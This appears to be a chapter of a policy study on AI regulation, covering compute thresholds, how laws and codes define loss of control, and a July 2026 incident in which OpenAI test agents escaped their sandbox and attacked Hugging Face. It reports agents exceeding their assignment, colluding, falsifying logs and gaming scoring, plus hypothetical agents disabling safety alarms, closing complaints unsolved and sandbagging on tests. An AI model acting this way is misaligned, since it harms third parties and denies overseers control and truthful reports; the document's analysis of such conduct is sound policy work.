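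More recent criticism concerns the compute that a model uses after training. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which often improves the result. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. Its training compute stays the same however long it reasons and however many copies are running. Adams and colleagues note that it is unclear whether California's threshold counts any compute used after training. They add that the threshold would miss small models that learned from the outputs of larger ones, and groups of small models that are more capable together than alone.

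A misaligned agent can cause harm even if its model's training run is too small to report. Suppose the water company's agent that disabled the alarms runs on a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. The training took 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion = 9 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold in Biden's order, so its developer would have had nothing to report. The hospital lost its water because of the agent's goal and what the agent was connected to, and the size of the training run doesn't measure either.

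*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why regulators keep choosing such measures anyway. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the only features common to all its uses tend to be technical ones such as compute and size. These are easy to define and measure but often poor guides to harm. Wang and colleagues call rules based on them "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and would rather regulate what people use AI for and what happens as a result.

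That advice works for hiring software, where the use is known and the harm can be measured afterwards. It is less helpful for loss of control, because a model might deceive its developers or copy itself during training, before it has customers or a defined use. A regulator that waits for a use would learn about this too late, so an early warning is worth having even from a poor measure.

### The threshold as a first filter

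Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of danger. They see a threshold as a first filter for choosing a few models to examine more closely.

This defence is fairly convincing for a duty to report. If ten companies had shared the 5,000 hours that BIS expected, each would have spent 500 hours a year on its reports. That is a small burden for a company that can spend $100 million on a single training run, so it matters little if most of the reported models are harmless. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reports that those who wrote such rules called them an imperfect starting point. It also quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who asked what would happen if 10^26 was the size of model needed to "cure cancer". Biden's order would have allowed a company to train that model as long as it told the government.

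The defence gets weaker as more depends on the compute figure. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could treat compute as one indicator of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm. A court that did so might let off the developer of the water company's agent because its model was small. A filter also needs to be backed by other checks. Biden's order required companies to report safety test results, which could have revealed a deceptive model above the threshold, but it had no other way to find one below it.

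### Thresholds in force in late 2026

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds, at 10^25 operations. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* lists it alongside the one in Biden's order. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU threshold when trained on 16.7 trillion tokens. Clark predicted in 2024 that the threshold would cover far more companies than legislators expected, including European ones such as Mistral. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, and a developer whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

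California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Adams and colleagues, it improves on Biden's order by counting operations used for later modifications as well as the original training. This covers a developer who takes a model from just below the threshold and trains it further. A state agency must review the definition every year and recommend changes to the legislature. South Korea's AI law, which also took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold. New York's law on frontier models is due to take effect in January 2027.

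The 10^26 threshold has therefore remained in use after the end of the order that first gave it legal force. *Frontier AI Regulation* offered the number as an example, and nobody has shown that AI becomes dangerous at that point. Biden's order adopted it, followed by the export rule on model weights, since withdrawn, and then by legislators in California and South Korea. Adams and colleagues observe that critics objected to California's threshold less loudly than to earlier ones, probably because similar thresholds were already in other prominent laws. Kingdon would have called this softening up. Compute reporting began as a search for a way to deal with a danger, but by 2025 legislators could take a ready-made threshold from earlier rules.

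In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service says that the order treats advanced AI as a potential dual-use tool, much as Biden's did, but stops short of licensing. Developers that don't take part have no duty under the order to report a training run of any size.

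## Loss of control: how laws and codes define it

A compute threshold identifies which models a regulator should examine, but not what the regulator should look for. For biased hiring software and harmful chatbots, governments could draw on decades of law about what counts as discrimination or a defect. They had nothing similar for loss of control, although many of them agreed in 2023 that it was a danger.

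### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments including those of the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit of November 2023. The declaration lists "unintended issues of control", a phrase also used in the AI Act's preamble, alongside deliberate misuse as a source of substantial risk from the most capable models. The signatories accepted that the harm could be catastrophic.

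The Declaration's signatories promised to study the risks together, meet again and develop their own policies, but they accepted no duty to prevent loss of control. Each country remained free to classify risks according to its "applicable legal frameworks". The Declaration doesn't explain what an issue of control is, how anyone would recognise one, or who would then have to act. A text that both the United States and China could sign was unlikely to contain a precise test. President Biden's order, issued two days earlier, did require reports on models that might evade human control.

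The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI's risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, which became the International AI Safety Report. Many later writers have used its definition of loss of control.

### Five texts and their tests

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice to accompany the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission calls the Code voluntary, so a company may show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The rules themselves are binding, though, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also reproduces the part of the Code that covers loss of control, the *Safety & Security Chapter*. In a statement printed with it, the experts who led the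 drafting say they expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

Two American texts followed on the same day, 29 September 2025. California enacted SB 53, whose full wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill was still in committee the following March, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), industry opposition might keep it there.

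New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes both its main definitions from California. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) provides a scientific definition to compare with the legal ones.

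| Text | Test | What the test turns on | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | A foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One of three ways this can happen is the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". | The model's behaviour and the size of the possible injury | Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. |
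| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Also, a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. | The resulting injury or, for deception, the model's behaviour and the added risk | Developers must tell the state within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. |
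| RAISE Act | The same two definitions | The same | Large developers must publish a similar plan. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger. |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Any one of seven things, including breaking operators' rules, subverting shutdown, and pursuing goals that designers or operators did not intend | The model's aims or its behaviour | Developers must take part in federal testing and may not release a model otherwise. |
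| EU Code of Practice | "Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The human ability to intervene | Companies that sign must assess the risk before release and reduce it until it is acceptable. |
| International AI Safety Report | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | The human ability to intervene, then and later | None |

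The two state laws and the federal bill cover only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. In California and New York, a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

The penalties differ more than the definitions. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. New York can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Under the federal bill, a developer that stayed out of the testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year.

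### A hospital without water for an evening

Suppose the water company's agent runs on a model large enough for all these texts to apply. It disables the alarms and blocks manual control, and the hospital loses its water. The engineer regains control of the pumps by midnight, and nobody is hurt.

Under the two state laws, the model's developer would have nothing to report. No one died or was injured, and if the agent deceived anyone, it was the water company's engineer. The deception clause covers only a model that deceives its developer. If one patient had died, the same behaviour could have been a critical safety incident.

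The evening's events would clearly count as loss of control under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, because the agent altered safety constraints without authorisation. They would not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the engineer regained control within hours and with little difficulty.

The Code is harder to apply because its definition doesn't specify which humans have to lose control. The engineer couldn't direct the agent for an evening, but the developer could probably have cut off the agent's access to the model at any time. The Code also calls for a quick report when a model disrupts critical infrastructure, but only if the disruption is "serious and irreversible".

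So the only text that clearly treats the evening as a loss of control is a bill that Congress hasn't passed. Its definition has the opposite weakness of being too broad. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, including a chatbot that writes 120 words when its operator asked for 100. This is less of a problem because the senators use the term to tell the Department of Energy what to test for, and nobody would be fined for such a mistake.

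### Why injury is such a common trigger

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk using ideas that lawyers already know. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Judges have long experience of deciding what extortion is, but none of deciding when a model evades its developer's control, a phrase that SB 53 uses without explaining.

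California's SB 53 does not define loss of control, although a sentence in the legislature's findings lists it with hacking and biological attacks as an example of "catastrophic risks". The yearly review of the law's definitions covers only those that determine which models and developers are regulated. New York's findings repeat California's sentence up to "catastrophic risks" but omit all the examples, including loss of control.

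Laws and codes supplement their definitions of loss of control by requiring death or bodily injury, which is easy to establish and keeps the number of reports small. Product liability also requires harm. In both cases, the authorities learn about a dangerous model only after it has hurt somebody.

SB 53 and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) differ on when a company must report that a model's weights have left secure storage. Under SB 53, this is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, though the law's whistleblower protections use a wider version that includes damage to property. Companies that follow the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the removal of weights counts as one even if the model itself moved them and nobody was hurt. The deadline is ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.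 Loss of control has no deadline of its own, so a company would have to report it under one of these headings.

The American laws contain one test that can be met before anyone is hurt, the clause on a model deceiving its developer. Suppose a model doing routine programming work for its developer falsifies a log to hide what it did from the monitoring team. The developer would have to report this if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the same thing happened in an experiment designed to provoke it, it would not count as a reportable incident. This exception is sensible, because having to report the results could discourage developers from running such experiments. But the developer judges, at least at first, whether the risk has materially increased.

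The wording also draws partly on product law. California's findings divide AI's catastrophic risks into malicious uses and malfunctions. The scientists' report likewise lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The term "malfunction" suits a kettle that doesn't do what its maker built it to do, but a misaligned model may do exactly what its training rewarded, as the shop's complaints agent did when it closed complaints without solving them.

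### Stix and colleagues' three degrees

Two groups of researchers have argued that the concept of loss of control needs refining. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for a definition that officials could act on and didn't find one. They work at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

Existing definitions disagreed about how capable an AI system must be before people can lose control of it. Some required superintelligence, while others required only a sufficiently capable machine. They also disagreed about whether people could regain control after losing it. The EU Code allows for that, whereas most of the scientific definitions suggest that recovery would be very difficult or impossible. Definitions from other industries did not help, because they describe different problems. In car safety, loss of control can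 mean a vehicle turning away from the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal information.

Stix and colleagues thought this confusion could lead officials either to raise the alarm over minor events until nobody believed them, or to fail to recognise an early warning.

They therefore proposed degrees of loss of control, based on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. After placing 12 scenarios from the literature on these scales, they distinguished three degrees:

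- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The stockroom agent that kept ordering goods and the evening without water would both be deviations. The boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss comes from an existing government document, the US Strategic National Risk Assessment, which sets how much economic damage makes an event count as national. The researchers describe all their boundaries as approximate.

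This lets officials discuss a small failure without dismissing it or predicting catastrophe. It is less useful as a trigger for a legal duty, because the grade depends heavily on how much harm was done. If a model almost escapes its developer's control but a technician happens to notice in time, there may be no harm to grade.

Researchers don't yet understand well enough which abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control. Stix and colleagues therefore base their practical advice on where a company uses an AI system, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do, rather than on the model's aims. The water company, for instance, could ask why an agent that sets pump speeds needs permission to change the alarms. Computer security has long had a rule for this, the "principle of least privilege", under which a program gets only the access it needs. Stix and colleagues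 wanted something officials could use at once, so they turned to an existing technique, as legislators had.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses a graded scale. At its fifth level, corrective measures no longer work and few ways remain to contain the harm. Neither California nor New York has adopted such a scale.

### Chin and colleagues on what control is

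In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (June 2026, revised July 2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that people who write at length about losing control seldom establish what control is, so the discussion rests on "surprisingly weak foundations".

One definition of control is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control depends on whether people can get what they need, and command over a machine is only one means to that. For example, a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

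According to Chin and colleagues, someone in control needs four things and can lose control if any one of them fails. They must be able to set and change goals. They need a working control loop, meaning they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls "requisite variety". The goals of the different parts of their system must also be compatible.

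The water company example shows how these failures can combine. The agent's goal of saving electricity conflicted with the company's goal of supplying water. The company had no alarms to alert it to the problem, and the engineer had no manual controls for intervening. The company lost control even though there was no dramatic takeover by the agent, which is one of the paper's main points. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far less capable than a superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that this has long been possible.

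As a legal test, the definition would be far too broad, since it would also cover a town that fails to achieve its goals because a pipe bursts. It works better for finding ambiguities in other definitions, because applying it requires asking who is in control and of what. SB 53, for example, refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user". Suppose a user orders an agent to delete a safety record, and the developer has trained it to refuse such orders. The agent escapes the user's control if it refuses and the developer's if it obeys. This ambiguity would matter in court only if mass harm was possible, but California wrote the law for such cases.

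Slow changes are another difficulty. Chin and colleagues discuss earlier work on how people might gradually lose influence over the economy and the state as AI makes more of the decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI researchers, includes "passively ceding control" in its definition of loss of control. The California and New York laws exclude nearly all such gradual loss because they require a catastrophic risk to arise from a single incident. If a government handed its decisions to AI one at a time over twenty years, there might never be an incident to report.

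### No agreed measure of misalignment

A duty that applies before harm occurs needs a test whose result two people can check and agree on. An auditor can divide one group's hiring rate by another's, and an exporter can multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, but there is no comparable calculation for misalignment.

According to the International AI Safety Report, a loss of control would require AI systems that have the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. Developers can test many capabilities, and a regulator could inspect what a company lets its systems do. A propensity is much harder to establish. Researchers can't yet reliably read a model's aims from its parameters, so they rely largely on how it behaves in tests. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.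 The report's contributors disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines deception to include cases where a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. Companies that sign the Code must design their tests to minimize this risk.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that today's AI systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. It distinguishes evidence about particular capabilities from evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. If researchers must take this much care to interpret a test result, a state emergency office or a judge is unlikely to find it easier.

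SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a company's reassurance about misalignment was false when even specialists have no agreed way to check it. ARI, an American advocacy group, predicts in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The public will also see little of the evidence, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals.

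The lack of a measure explains why no law sets a numerical limit on misalignment, but not why California and New York left "loss of control" undefined. Legislators could have described it in words, as the EU Code does in a single sentence. Courts routinely decide negligence cases without a unit for carelessness, and they infer what defendants intended from what they did.

### The case for broad wording

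The Code's wording is deliberately broad. Companies that sign it accept that AI changes quickly and that they should read each term in light of its purpose, so that the Code remains "future-proof". They also accept the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. A list of dangerous behaviours written in 2025 would have covered only those researchers had already noticed, and a developer could have complied by checking for those alone.

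The Code makes up for its broad definition of loss of control with a detailed procedure. CSET explains that developers must always assess four risks, including loss of control, and repeat the process until every risk is acceptable. The Code lists misalignment with human intent among the possible sources of risk, so a company can't avoid the subject just by showing that nobody has been hurt. The company must normally also bring in outside evaluators.

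Each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Officials need enough expertise to challenge those criteria, which is presumably why the drafters asked the Commission to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 people. A broad definition gives a well-staffed regulator room to act, but if the regulator lacks expert staff, companies will in practice decide what the definition means.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) favors a narrow definition. It adopts the International AI Safety Report's wording because that covers only catastrophes, which call for a different kind of response than lesser incidents. The International AI Safety Report's definition seems to have become stricter over time. Its 2025 edition required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025).

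These positions are compatible, because a definition can reasonably vary with the duty attached to it. Emergency planners want few alarms, while a testing programme should record even minor disobedience. This is a good answer to the complaint that no common definition exists, but a weaker defence of the two state laws, under which a company must decide within days whether an incident has occurred and may be fined if it is wrong.

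### Named in law, but with borrowed duties

Since 2025 the EU's Code has required companies that sign it to assess the danger of loss of control, and California and New York have written it into statutes. The concern came from researchers who had worried about it for years, and no existing law was a natural fit. A strong solution-first account would therefore have predicted that officials would leave it out.

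Most of the duties, though, already exist in other industries, where companies publish plans, assess risks, report incidents and submit to tests. Even the federal bill, which comes closest to defining misalignment, relies on a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories. The evidence therefore still fits a weaker version of the theory, in which the danger reached the agenda independently of the available techniques, but those techniques determined what companies would have to do about it.

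Politics explains much of the rest. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely. A shutdown requirement is about as direct a remedy for loss of control as a legislature could choose, and other industries have used emergency stops for generations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, doesn't require a shutdown capability.

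Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, developers had to describe how their tests assessed whether a model could evade control, according to the New York State Senate. It also counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been injured. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the text with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back some stricter terms, including the 72-hour deadline, but gave up the broader definition of an incident, which depended on a model's behaviour. Under the final Act, large developers must still describe how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight when they use it internally.

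## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the laws applied to it

In July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, although nobody had asked them to.

In agenda-setting research, a "focusing event" is a sudden event that draws attention to a neglected danger. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that officials had often dismissed warnings of such incidents as alarmist. Some experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", an event like the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant. Researchers had already named and described this danger, so the break-in is a fairly good test of whether officials would redefine it to fit existing laws.

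### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack and had turned off safeguards that normally block such activity. The company meant to confine the agents to an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

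OpenAI then gave access to three researchers working for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI first said the agents were after the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

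The agents were misaligned in much the same way as the shop's complaints agent, because they pursued a passing score while OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking ability. OpenAI had also lost control of them for a few days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with the test. The intrusion wasn't misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

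Training may be part of the cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some agents received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings during an earlier training run, and that OpenAI accepts this can reinforce the behaviour.

The researchers had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated the attack, as Greenblatt's shorter post of the same name (2026) explains. OpenAI also limited them to a period beginning on 26 June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Their findings are therefore much more informative about the agents than about the company, whose conduct California later sued over.

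### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, people would probably call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment. But the main American law against hacking punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in.

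California's SB 53 looked more promising because legislators wrote it for the most capable AI models. Arnold and Llerena compared the break-in with the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, and one of those covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the break-in, so it doesn't qualify under that category.

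The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three requirements.

First, the model must use deception against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had hidden anything. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. This makes deception easier to show, but the agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring software, and Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A court might disregard that difference, since a burglar who tampers with a security camera deceives the guard watching the screen even if he never thinks about the guard.

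Second, the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. Their reading seems closer to the law's wording, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking against a set target, not deception or an attack on a real company.

Third, the incident must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. SB 53 includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the possible causes. But the harm to Hugging Face was limited, and Arnold and Llerena think this requirement would be the hardest to meet.

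State officials reached the same conclusion with less hesitation. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. The public knows about the break-in because the two companies announced it. Reports to the state are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing, but the state's position is that it didn't have to.

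New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so their laws would probably give the same answer. The other definitions of loss of control give several different ones:

- The federal AI Risk Evaluation Act, which is still a bill, would clearly cover the break-in, because the agents broke their operator's rules and pursued goals that OpenAI had not intended.
- Under the EU's Code of Practice the answer is uncertain. OpenAI couldn't reliably direct agents whose activities it didn't know about, but it could presumably have shut them down once it knew. The EU's rules also concern models on the European market, while OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype that it did not intend to release.
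- The International AI Safety Report's definition would exclude the break-in, since regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly.

Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 requires a company to know too much before it reports. The company may need a long investigation to find out whether an agent was deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe has increased, but a report is meant to start that investigation.

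SB 53 also imposes duties that don't depend on an injury. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They must also follow their own published safety plans. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims that OpenAI released new models in September without publishing the loss-of-control assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the claim is right, the state could more easily punish OpenAI for not publishing an assessment of loss of control than for not reporting an actual loss of control.

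### California turns to older laws

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in August and sent OpenAI a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. It doesn't cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter in the case because the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to sue over breaches of other laws.

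Both tools are much older than AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of any kind. Bonta's office has also used it against people who distribute code for 3D-printed guns, in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*. Public nuisance dates from medieval England, where it was used against people who blocked roads or fouled rivers. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The Florida Attorney General's Office had already combined nuisance with a claim of deceptive trade practices in a suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users.

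Bonta describes the event partly as a deception of the public so that he can use the Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The victims of this wrong are the customers and members of the public who believed OpenAI, more than Hugging Face, whose computers the agents attacked. A developer that ran the same tests without promising to be careful would have been just as dangerous but would have deceived nobody, so Bonta would have had to rely on his other arguments.

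This description also affects the size of the penalty. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 losses of control as violations, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In an earlier case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted misleading communications and imposed penalties of about $302 million on Johnson & Johnson. The state therefore has a strong financial reason to emphasise what OpenAI told people.

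In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. Nuisance law dates from the Middle Ages, and the state can use it before anyone is hurt. A product liability claim requires an injured person, and most of SB 53's definition of an incident applies only after someone is hurt.

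A nuisance claim may still fail. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to let the state use nuisance law against an opioid manufacturer, partly because it thought this stretched the law too far. California courts have been more receptive, including in a case about lead paint, but lead paint stays on a wall and can be removed. It is less clear what removing the hazard would mean for a company that trains new models every few months.

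### "Rogue" agents and foreseeable harm

Bonta rejects the idea that the agents went rogue. In the complaint, he attributes "science fiction fantasies" of AI systems running amok to press coverage and OpenAI's own statements. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and refers to it as OpenAI's attack. But he also writes that OpenAI learned of "its loss of control" only after Hugging Face told it, and warns of future "loss-of-control" events.

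These statements fit together if loss of control means what it usually means in a road accident. A lorry driver who sets off with worn brakes may lose control on a hill, and we blame the driver, not the lorry. Bonta's calling the models unpredictable doesn't change this, because the driver could foresee that the lorry might hit a car, even if he didn't know which one.

Bonta had a good legal reason to tell the story this way. In the lead paint case, the companies were liable because they had known about the danger. If the agents' behaviour had been a complete surprise, OpenAI would have a much better defence. In July, Arnold and Llerena found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had expected its agents to escape. OpenAI has since disclosed warning signs that make Bonta's account more plausible, but no court has yet decided what the company knew and when.

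The choice of law shifted the emphasis of the official description from the agents' aims to the company's carelessness and promises. But the older concern remained, although the solution-first account might have predicted that it would disappear. Bonta writes that OpenAI's models deceive and take destructive actions to complete their tasks, and quotes current and former employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He didn't need that quotation to show that OpenAI had misled its customers. The state's lawsuit uses researchers' vocabulary that doesn't appear in the laws on which it is based.

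Officials elsewhere mostly described the event as a breach of computer security. A group of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI called it a security breach, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). Bonta's own press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), announces a suit over "cybersecurity incidents". This description is accurate but incomplete. A company that has suffered a security breach usually finds and repairs the weak point, and that repair wouldn't change what the agents were trying to do.

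### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) includes the same reply. Pusateri said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He called the problem "misaligned model activity".

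OpenAI, the defendant, used the researchers' term "misalignment" more readily than the state did. The company had an interest in using the term, because it looks less to blame if the cause is an unsolved scientific problem that affects the whole industry than if the cause is a badly guarded test.

The facts partly support Pusateri. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI's, and by the end of September, when Ortutay (2026) published *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, the known incidents also involved Google. But similar incidents at other labs do little to rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. They may even help Bonta, because a problem that every lab has identified is foreseeable.

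OpenAI had meanwhile asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

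This definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face but would miss much else. The water company's agent, for example, didn't touch any confidential information. According to Bonta, OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. The definition wouldn't cover that, because those systems don't belong to a third party. OpenAI separately proposes stronger protections against models that get round a developer's internal security, but its definition of an incident is based on the event that had just happened and describes the danger as a data breach.

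### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Legislators had considered some stronger remedies before the break-in. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a shutdown requirement and would have required yearly audits by outsiders. Mission Local reports that eight of California's members of Congress had urged a veto and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the break-in.

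Wiener may be right, but he is defending his own bill. SB 1047 counted a model's unrequested actions as a safety incident only if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so lawyers could have argued over it much as they are now arguing over SB 53. The audits SB 1047 would have required are a better reason to regret its veto. METR's researchers had access to OpenAI only because the company allowed it, and they had to accept its limits on what they could examine.

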